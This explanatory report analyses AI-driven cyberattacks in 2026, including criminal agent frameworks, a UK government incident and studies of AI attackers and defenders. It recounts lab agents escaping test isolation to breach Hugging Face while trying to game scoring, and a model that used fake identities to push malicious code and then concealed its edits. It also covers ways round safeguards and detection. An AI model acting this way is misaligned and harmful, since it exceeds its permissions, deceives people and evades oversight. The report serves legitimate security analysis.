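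Attackers also use other frameworks. Google saw them use CAIRN against organisations including American aerospace companies, and a modified version of PentAGI surveyed organisations in Asia between late August and early October. By November, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had responded to "numerous incidents" involving such frameworks in federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026).

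It is harder to say how common these attacks are. The company Infrawatch found 10,848 services running such frameworks on 8,105 machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Some of those machines presumably belong to legitimate testers, since the software was made for them. The count measures how far the software has spread, so the number of attacks could be much lower, or much higher if each machine attacks many targets.

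The frameworks do more of the planning than LameHug's model did. The NCSC says they can plan the steps of an attack, examine the results and adapt their next attempts. A person sets the goal, the agents decide much of how to reach it, and both may check the results. But the investigators' public accounts include the length and outcome of an attack, not how often a person intervened, so the operator of a three-hour intrusion could have left the agents alone throughout or corrected them every ten minutes.

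The targets were also easy. In guidance published on 24 November, the NCSC said the frameworks mostly exploited default or leaked passwords, badly configured systems and similar mistakes. It said they made attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper, but did not give attackers abilities that ordinary attackers lacked. The FBI, by contrast, stressed that people with minimal expertise could now run complex operations. Both can be true, because an ability already common among skilled attackers can be new to someone without their skills.

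The ARTEX attacks are good evidence that agents can derive intermediate goals, work with incomplete information and recover from some failures on real networks, but poor evidence on whether agents can devise a new method against a well-protected target, which AISI tested in Zero Energy.

The frameworks may also change how attackers choose their targets, even when a person makes the final decision. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues that skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets. Agents are cheap enough to run that they can examine an obscure organisation's old websites and forgotten systems just as closely. The person may then choose only a country or an industry and leave the agents to find the vulnerable organisations in it.

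### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays pensions and benefits, reported disruption to some of its online services on 27 November 2026 and then confirmed that a cyberattack had caused it. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the "speed and nature of the activity" indicated an attack "enabled using AI tools", according to Daily Sabah's *Cyberattack on UK's pensions department 'enabled' by AI*.

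IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that, at that point, the government had not publicly identified any particular AI tool or method, and nobody had said who was responsible. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had no evidence that customers' data had been lost, but was still investigating whether the attackers had seen or taken anything. Pension and benefit payments continued as normal.

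Burnham may have had information he could not share. The reason he gave in public, the attack's speed, is weak evidence of AI by itself, because ordinary automated tools, including worms, can also act faster than a person. A more specific sign of AI would be an intruder that met an unexpected obstacle and tried something sensible within seconds. The attack came during a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC had seen since September, which makes Burnham's claim more plausible. But an attack "enabled" by AI could involve any level of autonomy, from a person who asked a chatbot for advice to an agent that worked alone.

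### The four questions applied to each case

| Case | Target | Route | Steps | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LameHug, 2025 | People | People, in a script | Malware, using commands the model wrote | No known check by the model |
| GTG-1002, 2025 | People | Claude, with approval from people at important points | Mostly Claude | Claude, then people |
| Six-hour credential theft, 2026 | A person chose the first victim; agents searched for others | Written playbooks, adjusted by agents | A person for the first break-in, then agents | Agents, at least for technical errors |
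| exploit_agent, 2026 | Probably a person, at least in part | Models, for the break-in only | Models and their tools, for the break-in only | Unknown |
| Agent captured by Symantec, 2026 (design only) | Model | Model | Model's tools | Unknown |
| DeepSeek agent described by Unit 42, 2026 | Model, under a person's orders | Model for its own attacks | Model began attacks; a person caused the confirmed damage | Unknown |
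| ARTEX and CAIRN attacks, 2026 | Mostly people | Agents, from a person's goal | Mostly agents | Agents; people's part unknown |
| DWP, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The clearest change between LameHug and the ARTEX attacks is in who chose the steps. In 2025 the LameHug operators wrote the whole sequence in advance. A year later, attackers could state a goal and let agents choose many of the steps. Evidence about who checked the results is the most limited.

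The cases in the table are also not a fair sample of AI-driven attacks. Google found exploit_agent because its operator left a server exposed, and Symantec caught the agent it reported because the attackers' software could not distinguish a decoy from a real model. More careful attackers are less likely to appear in such reports. Anthropic found GTG-1002 through its own records, but an attacker who runs a downloaded model on their own computers leaves no record with an AI company. So the lack of a confirmed intrusion that ran from start to finish without people is only moderate evidence that none has happened.

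There is also a bias in the other direction, because many of these reports come from companies that sell AI models or security products, and claiming a "first" attracts attention. Google, for example, announced exploit_agent on social media together with its own AI-based defence product. This is a reason to rely on the reports' technical findings over their promotional claims, but it doesn't suggest that the findings are false.

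Investigators could answer all four questions from a complete log of a successful intrusion that included every message a person sent to the agents. Outside investigators almost never get such a log from a criminal or a spy. AI laboratories have had much better records of attacks their own agents carried out on real systems during tests.

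## What happened when laboratories' own agents attacked real systems?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a service that hosts AI models. Later that month, AISI caught agents in its own tests targeting real people and organisations, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations. In each case, people set the agents a task but did not choose the targets or how to reach them. The testers had detailed records of the agents' actions and reasoning, so the incidents are unusually good evidence of how agents plan attacks on live systems without human direction.

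### The attack on Hugging Face

The most detailed account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and submit a piece of secret text, called a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

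| July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents start the main message exchange |
| 9 | A coordinating agent begins to hand out work |
| 10 | An agent finds working Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet and shares them |
| 11, early morning | The same agent finds a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, and hundreds of others soon switch to the attack |
| 11, afternoon | Another agent runs its own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and the agents spread to other systems |
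| 12 | Many agents stop at the same moment, for unknown reasons |
| 13 | Hugging Face shuts out the rest |

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible, because the specified weakness does not lead to the flag. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they got the flag. METR infers that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, since private files there might include records of other ExploitGym runs.

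Fortune (2026) had reported a month earlier that the agents were looking for answers to the test and did not know they were hacking. METR's explanation has better support, because its investigators could search about 1,300 records of the agents' reasoning and actions. Many agents were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution, so stolen answers would have been little use to them. They also acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment.

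OpenAI's scoring did not include the check the agents expected, so an agent could have got full marks by submitting the calculated flag. The agents could not easily find this out, because each one shut down after submitting its answer and could not report the result to the others. Hundreds of agents therefore carried out a difficult attack to get information they did not need. By 13 July they had still not found a general way to fool the scoring program.

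### How the agents divided the work

The agent that started the main message exchange handed its project to a new agent, which arrived about ten hours later with the same task and a much larger token budget. The first agent sent it a file of notes. The new agent then split the problem into three intermediate goals that no person had supplied: replacing the program the agents were supposed to attack, altering the records of their actions, or interfering with the scoring.

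The coordinating agent then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed parts of the work on. Nine of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Other agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face and assigned each participant a specific part.

Agents usually shared discoveries immediately. After one agent found a way to read files on the Hugging Face server, another reproduced the result before most of the group joined in. This check reduced the risk that hundreds of agents would build on a false claim of success.

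The agents also invented rules for working together, which let them claim ownership of a shared resource, ask others to hold off, or veto a step. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. The rules did not always work. One agent proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when nobody replied.

Some of their experiments would have been impossible for an agent working alone. Agents near the end of their budgets ran tests that could ruin their own task but give the others useful information. METR thinks the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time, but says it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

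METR's account may make the agents look better organised than they were. Three investigators had six days to examine records that were often millions of tokens long, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them. The model made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. The message counts and the main events are more reliable than judgments about how well the agents cooperated.

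### Recovery from failure

One team of agents had put a modified program in a shared store and allowed only one member to change it. The program disappeared, and that member stopped responding. A teammate tested its own copy of the program and checked how the team had handled an earlier absence. It then announced a countdown and restored the program when nobody objected. The missing agent later returned and thanked the teammate.

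The main coordinator also seems to have recognised a dead end. It assigned other agents to check whether Hugging Face's systems were running the programs the agents were supposed to attack. They found no sign of this, and the coordinator appeared to drop the idea. But its record ends shortly afterwards, so it may have run out of budget instead.

The group coped less well with losing its leaders. All eleven agents that METR identified as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped by early on 12 July. Activity fell sharply, partly because the attack had produced little of use.

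When Hugging Face cut off access the next day, one of the remaining agents correctly reported that its login details no longer worked. Another mistook the error for a temporary overload and decided to wait. An intruder that makes this mistake will keep following a plan that the defenders have already blocked.

### Seven hundred agents and one company

A large group has a much better chance than a single agent of finding each difficult step. If each of N agents independently finds it with probability p, the chance that at least one does is:

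P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each agent has only a 0.5% chance of making a discovery, the chance that at least one agent in a group of 700 makes it is 97%, and once that agent shares it, all of them can use it. The true advantage is smaller, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Even so, the break-in is only weak evidence that one of these agents could have done it alone.

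The same agent, out of hundreds, found both the login details and the way to read the server's files, which would be a strange coincidence if only luck were involved. It probably had an advantage because it was already working on Hugging Face while most of the others were working on something else.

Other conditions favoured the agents. Some had the budget to run for days, which few criminals could afford on this scale. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and METR thinks the usual filters would probably have blocked many of the actions. An attacker who runs a downloaded model avoids such filters, but the model is likely to be weaker.

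Exposed login details made the attack easier to start, but the agents still had to find flaws in Hugging Face's software, widen their access and move through its internal systems. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also accessed other organisations' systems. The agents, at least as a group, kept pursuing a goal through several stages of an intrusion on live systems.

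### The maintainer who refused the code

Between 25 and 28 July, agents in an AISI test tried to deceive people on the internet. AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models on two ranges, deliberately giving the agents internet access and turning off the developers' filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model restricted to selected organisations, took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

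The most serious case was an attempted supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. A Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and needed one of the project's maintainers to approve it. The agent researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. After someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new identity.

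The agent had recognized that it needed the maintainer's approval, and it changed its approach when it met resistance. The plan failed because it depended on a person who became suspicious. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but warned that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented success.

The attack was also a poor way to complete the task. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, but in others it took unauthorized actions even though it had the instructions it needed. As at Hugging Face, agents put great effort into an attack that their task did not require. This is a weakness in planning, but it does not protect the people they target.

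### Why Mythos 5 continued

AISI's first explanation was that the agent pursued its assigned goal persistently and that deception emerged along the way. In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined the agent's reasoning by recreating the situation in simulations. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers gave the model a summary of what it had done so far. They then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would cause harm.

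Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. In its reasoning, it often stated that the targets were simulated, but its arguments were invalid. The attack rate did not fall when the researchers rewrote the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test.

AISI calls this motivated reasoning. If the model had attacked because it believed the targets were simulated, evidence that they were real should have made attacks less common. It did not, so the model's stated reason was probably not why it attacked.

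The targets in these experiments really were simulated, so the model may have recognised the simulation from clues it did not mention. That could explain its behaviour in the experiments, but not in the original incident, where the maintainer was real. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in other companies' models. A log can therefore show which step an agent chose without reliably explaining why.

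Models still vary greatly in their tendency to attack. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic restarted the original run from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

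### Single agents in Anthropic's tests

The break-ins at three organisations happened during misconfigured Anthropic tests, and a fourth incident came to light in August. In the incident that most concerned Anthropic, Mythos 5 worked persistently to get a malicious package onto PyPI, the main public source of Python software. The model repeatedly described the setting as a simulation in its reasoning, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic edited the record to make this clearer, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked.

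In each incident, one agent worked alone for 10 to 34 hours, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*. A single agent can therefore sustain action on live systems without hundreds of others cooperating. But the instructions had not specified which systems the agents were allowed to attack, and the usual safeguards were off.

### What 10 runs out of 122 means

AISI found unsanctioned actions in ten runs, about 8% of the total. Nine of these were Mythos 5 runs, or 21% of that model's 43. GPT-5.6 Sol took two such actions, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

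The behaviour may have arisen independently in fewer than nine runs, because one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI also says most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity by one agent.

The rate also depends on how often agents get an opportunity. At Hugging Face, the 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of all the agents OpenAI had launched. But of the 533 agents that had been using the message exchange for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents as serious as its four. Most of those transcripts presumably came from work that gave the model no reason to attack anyone, so they are weak evidence of how often agents would attack real systems during a difficult security test with open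 internet access.

AISI's 8% mainly measures how often models go beyond their instructions under these conditions, so testers have reason to expect more such incidents if they keep the same settings. It is not a success rate either, because the most serious attempts failed. It also cannot measure how often a model would attack if someone ordered it to, since a model that never leaves the test may still be able to carry out an attack.

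## What still stands between a test result and a successful attack?

A suspicious maintainer stopped the most serious attack in AISI's July test, and Hugging Face shut out the agents that had broken into its systems. The cyber ranges that models now finish have no such people in them, so finishing one doesn't show whether a model could get past defenders who respond. A real attacker also has to get into the network first, and needs a capable model that will do the work.

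### Planning against an opponent

In a defended network, someone may change a password, disconnect a machine or set up a decoy during an attack, so an intruder's record of the network can become wrong even if the intruder made no mistakes. This doesn't happen in a planning puzzle, where nothing changes until the planner acts. If a login fails, the intruder may have copied the password wrongly and should try again. But the defenders may instead have noticed the intrusion and changed the password, in which case another attempt gives them more evidence.

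Every action could expose the intruder, so planning well means weighing what each action might achieve against that risk. Retrying failed steps greatly improves reliability in an undefended network, but in a defended one each retry makes detection more likely.

Suppose each of n actions independently has probability a of raising an alert that someone acts on. The chance of getting through all of them without a response is:

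P(no response) = (1 − a)ⁿ

With 200 actions and a 1% risk for each, the chance is about 13%. With 700 actions, it is less than 0.1%.

This assumes that the defenders stop the attack as soon as an alert appears. If they need r hours to respond and the attack takes T hours, alerts in the last r hours come too late to matter. If the actions are evenly spaced and r is less than T, the formula becomes:

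P(attack finishes) = (1 − a)^(n × (T − r)/T)

If r is at least as long as T, the defenders are always too late. The table applies the formula to 200 actions with a 1% risk each, using attack lengths from Zero Energy.

| Length of attack | Response after 1 hour | After 8 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42.6 hours (GPT-6 Astra's median) | 14% | 20% | 42% |
| 15.4 hours (GPT-6.2 Astra's median) | 15% | 38% | 100% |
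| 5.3 hours (GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run) | 20% | 100% | 100% |

Speed helps an attacker a lot against a team that responds the next day, but little against one that responds within an hour. It can also hurt the attacker. If working faster doubled the risk of each action to 2%, the 20% in the bottom row would fall to about 4%.

### How well models avoid detection

Models have improved much less at avoiding detection than at breaking in. On Irregular's evasion tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, even though evasion had far more room for improvement than the other two kinds of separate task. Astra scored 100% on both of those. Irregular reports that Astra solved 20 of the 22 separate tasks at least once, so the two it never solved must both be evasion tasks. With so few tasks, the test could miss a modest improvement, but it would probably have shown a large one.

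One possible reason is that evasion gives a model less feedback. A failed attack program often returns an error, but an intruder that triggers an alert may never find out.

Evidence from real attacks also suggests that agents are easy to notice. According to Help Net Security, Google found that the agentic frameworks attackers now use "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces in network traffic and code that make them easier to catch. Google expects them to become stealthier as the software and models improve. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026), a study of attack agents, found that the agents left traces that standard monitoring tools already check for, such as repeated attempts to obtain stored login details. It did not measure how often those traces would produce a reliable alert.

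AISI's ranges don't show whether models could carry out an attack unnoticed. The Last Ones did not penalise models for actions that would trigger an alert, as AISI noted in April, so the models had no reason to avoid them. Zero Energy had automatic protection software on its computers, but nobody investigated its warnings. The Astra models' success there shows only that they can get past some automatic defences.

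### Tests with live defenders

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) put an attacking agent and defending agents in the same network at the same time. The attacker was Claude Opus 4.6, and the defenders ran on either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model specialised in cybersecurity. On two of the networks, the attacker had an hour to collect flags from the machines.

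| Network | No defender | Defender on one machine | Defenders covering every machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

A defender on one machine did little to stop the attack, because the attacker used another machine with the same weakness. Defenders that covered the whole network stopped the attack completely, and a single agent that controlled every machine was enough to do this.

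The defenders succeeded mostly by closing the network before the attacker could establish itself. Some made the firewall rules so strict that every server became unreachable, which would be a serious failure for a company that needs its website. This is good evidence that early hardening works, but weaker evidence about how a model plans once an opponent starts responding. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes live contests in which defenders had to fix weaknesses without interrupting the services they protected. AI attackers had no significant advantage under that rule either, although the models were older.

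Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also used two larger networks built for professional training, where the defender got a 30-minute head start, full knowledge of the network and administrator passwords. On a military network, the attacker took over all 16 machines when it was alone and none when it faced a defender. On a company network, a defender running on Opus 4.6 slowed the attacker by a factor of three and cut the number of machines taken over by 45%.

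Detecting an attacker does little good without a competent response. When alias2-mini defended the company network, it detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 had. But it failed to change the passwords and locked itself out, and the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

In June, *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) added 20 contests, ten on a company network and ten on a military one. Opus 4.6 attacked, imitating one of five known state hacking groups each time. It succeeded in all ten on the company network, taking over between 2 and 12 machines, and in none on the military network. This pattern held whichever group it imitated and whichever model defended, so the design of the network seems to have mattered most.

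The June contests also show some planning against an opponent. In eight of the ten company contests, the attacker took control of the defender's system for managing computers and used it to send commands to other machines, a step that was in none of the profiles it was imitating. But on the military network, the attacker ran out of promising routes and kept repeating the same scans, which a real security team would have had plenty of time to notice.

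Both studies come mainly from Alias Robotics, which has an interest in showing that AI defenders work because it supplies alias2-mini to customers. Opus 4.6 is also much weaker than the Astra models and never finished The Last Ones in AISI's tests. A newer attacker might do better against the same defenders, but Irregular's evasion scores are a reason not to assume it would do so by staying hidden.

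### Alerts that nobody acts on

An alert stops an attack only if someone notices it and recognises what it means. Suppose each action raises an alert 5% of the time and the defenders act on one alert in five. Each action then has a 1% chance of drawing a response, as in the earlier example. If the defenders act on only one alert in 20, that chance falls to 0.25%, and the chance of completing 200 actions without a response rises from 13% to about 61%.

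AI models cannot yet reliably replace the people who read these alerts. In *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026) gave models a database of raw Windows records and asked them to find the exact times of malicious events, without hints about what to look for. The records came from more than 100 real attack procedures. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* reports that each search covered 75,000 to 135,000 records and allowed 50 queries.

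None of the 11 models tested passed. To pass, a model had to find more than half of the malicious events in every category of attacker goal, so a model that did well in most categories could still fail. The test also measures how well a model searches old records, whereas a defender in a live network can see an intruder's actions as they happen and may need to recognise only one of them.

### Getting into the network

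Models start AISI's ranges already connected to the target network, so a perfect score there is weak evidence of how often they could get in from outside. An agent with a 10% chance of getting into a company's network would fail nine times out of ten, even if it always succeeded once inside.

According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, an article on the NCSC's annual report, 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways: weaknesses in applications open to the internet, deceptive messages, misuse of genuine accounts, and weaknesses in remote-access services.

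Models have made the most visible progress on software weaknesses. Astra can find unknown flaws in real products, and exploit_agent tried to turn new patches into attacks without human help. The evidence on deceiving people is less clear, because Mythos 5 chose the right person to pressure in AISI's July incident but failed to persuade them. Getting genuine login details may take no skill if someone has already leaked them, as happened at Hugging Face.

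Initial access is therefore a serious obstacle mainly for an attacker targeting one particular well-run organisation. Even that attacker can have a person break in first, then use the agent only for the later steps.

### Staying hidden for weeks

Speed doesn't help when attackers want to stay in the network. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, has warned that hostile states are gaining access to the technology behind critical infrastructure now so they can disrupt it in a future conflict. His main example, according to ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks*, is Volt Typhoon, a campaign against mostly American infrastructure.

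An intruder with a 2% chance of being found on any day has about a 55% chance of staying hidden for 30 days and about a 3% chance of staying hidden for 180. To last that long, it needs to reduce the daily risk, mainly by doing very little. It has to plan long periods of waiting and recognise when a useful action is not worth the risk of being found.

Current agents show few signs of this restraint. They repeat failed actions and explore more than they need to, and the tests reward them for reaching a goal within a token budget. The longest runs described so far lasted days. An attacker doesn't need to keep a model running for months, because an ordinary program could restart it occasionally with notes from its last session. But the model would then depend on notes about a network that might have changed since.

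### Safeguards on public models

AISI turned off the Astra models' safeguards for Zero Energy, so a customer who gave the public version the same goal should get a different result. OpenAI has said that the public GPT-6.2 Astra has stricter limits and customers need separate verification to use its cybersecurity functions, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes training the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company considers potentially high-risk.

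Long attacks give these safeguards many chances to work. A filter that catches only 1% of harmful requests would probably catch at least one of 200 such requests, and the developer could then close the account. Anthropic used automated safeguards and human investigation to find the 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity. Monitoring therefore catches some attackers, but we can't tell from that number what proportion it catches or how much they had done by then. GTG-1002 had already broken into several organisations when it was caught.

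Attackers also have ways round safeguards:

- They can disguise the work. A request to test a company's security looks much the same whether or not the company has agreed to it, and a harness can divide an attack into tasks that look harmless separately.
- They can use a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to ignore its restrictions. In February 2026 AISI published an automated method for producing jailbreaks that worked against the best-defended systems of the time.
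- They can use somebody else's account. Help Net Security reports that criminals resell stolen access to leading models, as well as jailbroken models, for between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens. At those prices, the 73.1 million tokens in GPT-6.2 Astra's median Zero Energy run would cost between about $7 and $1,800.

A stolen AI account hides who the attacker is, but it doesn't turn off the model's filters. The account may also stop working at any time, which can end a long attack partway through even if the target has noticed nothing. In one case, attackers made millions of requests to AI models in about 24 hours before someone cancelled the stolen login details.

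### Models that anyone can download

None of these account controls apply to an open-weight model, which anyone can download, alter and run on their own computers. The developer cannot monitor its use, ban users or withdraw it. Users can often also undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the tasks in AISI's tests, but it usually complied when the testers simply asked again.

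In July 2026, AISI reported how far two such models lagged behind the best closed models, which people can use only through their developers' services.

| Open-weight model | Comparable model on short cyber tasks | Comparable model on The Last Ones | Cost of a 100-million-token run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier | About $46 |
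| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier | $1.19 |

AISI estimates that open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Both models were further behind on the range than on short tasks, which suggests that open-weight models have more trouble with long attacks than with separate skills. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests.

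The low cost lets an attacker make many attempts. For $10,000, someone could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 8,400 times or Opus 4.6 about 118 times. More runs won't get V4-Pro past a step it can never perform, but they could help an attacker look for easy victims among thousands of organisations.

AISI cautioned that its July results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the large improvements that began with Mythos Preview. One early sign that they might is that an open-weight model had finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts by August, about four months after Mythos Preview first did. But in July, AISI and CAISI found that another open-weight model, Kimi K3, still trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks.

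Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects open-weight models with abilities comparable to those of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to become available during 2027. He bases this on a lag of four to six months. OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, so that lag would put comparable models between January and March 2027, and his forecast allows for a longer delay.

### The NCSC's judgement in December 2026

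Haigh published the NCSC's view of the Zero Energy result on the same day as AISI's report. He called the result a significant step up in capability. Based on the security practices the NCSC commonly sees, he said it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK companies' networks on their own.

He also said the result was not proof that AI could "reliably compromise any hardened organization today", as Infosecurity Magazine quotes him, or evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team. According to Diario TI, he said such attacks would be detectable, but that this would help only if defenders reacted in time.

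These statements are consistent, because a model could take over a company network that nobody is monitoring and still fail against one with a good security team. The positive claim is modest, since "some" networks could mean a very small share. It is also about what the models could do, and safeguards may prevent most attackers from using that ability.

Haigh nevertheless advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He told them to fix weaknesses within hours instead of days, monitor their systems continuously, and prepare to isolate and restore compromised machines. Each of these measures either removes an attack route or shortens the response time (r in the earlier formula).

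### Are most targets easy anyway?

If most organisations have weak defences, an attacker may rarely need the abilities that models still lack. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* reports that most successful attacks still use known weaknesses, poor passwords or deception. The ARTEX attacks succeeded in much the same way. A company with no security team may not notice even a clumsy agent. A company that leaves an administrator's password unchanged gives attackers easy initial access.

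The NCSC's monitoring suggests that many organisations need help to notice intruders. In the year to August 2026, its Early Warning service told 8,500 organisations that they might have been compromised, according to ITPro, although some may already have known. In an earlier assessment of the threat to 2027, the NCSC predicted a "digital divide" between systems that keep up with AI-enabled attacks and a large proportion that are more vulnerable.

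Figures on successful attacks make the average organisation look weaker than it is, because they leave out the attacks that good defences stopped. If an attacker gets into eight of 200 targets, every one of those break-ins may involve a known flaw or a poor password. The other 192 organisations may have been well protected.

Easy targets also require little planning. Cheaper attacks on more of them could do great harm but wouldn't show that a model can carry out a sophisticated intrusion against an organisation watching for one.

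The remaining gaps therefore protect a bank with a good security team much more than a small company without one. They may also protect critical infrastructure less than its importance suggests. ITPro notes that many energy companies still depend on old systems that weren't designed to connect to the internet, and that some are difficult to patch.
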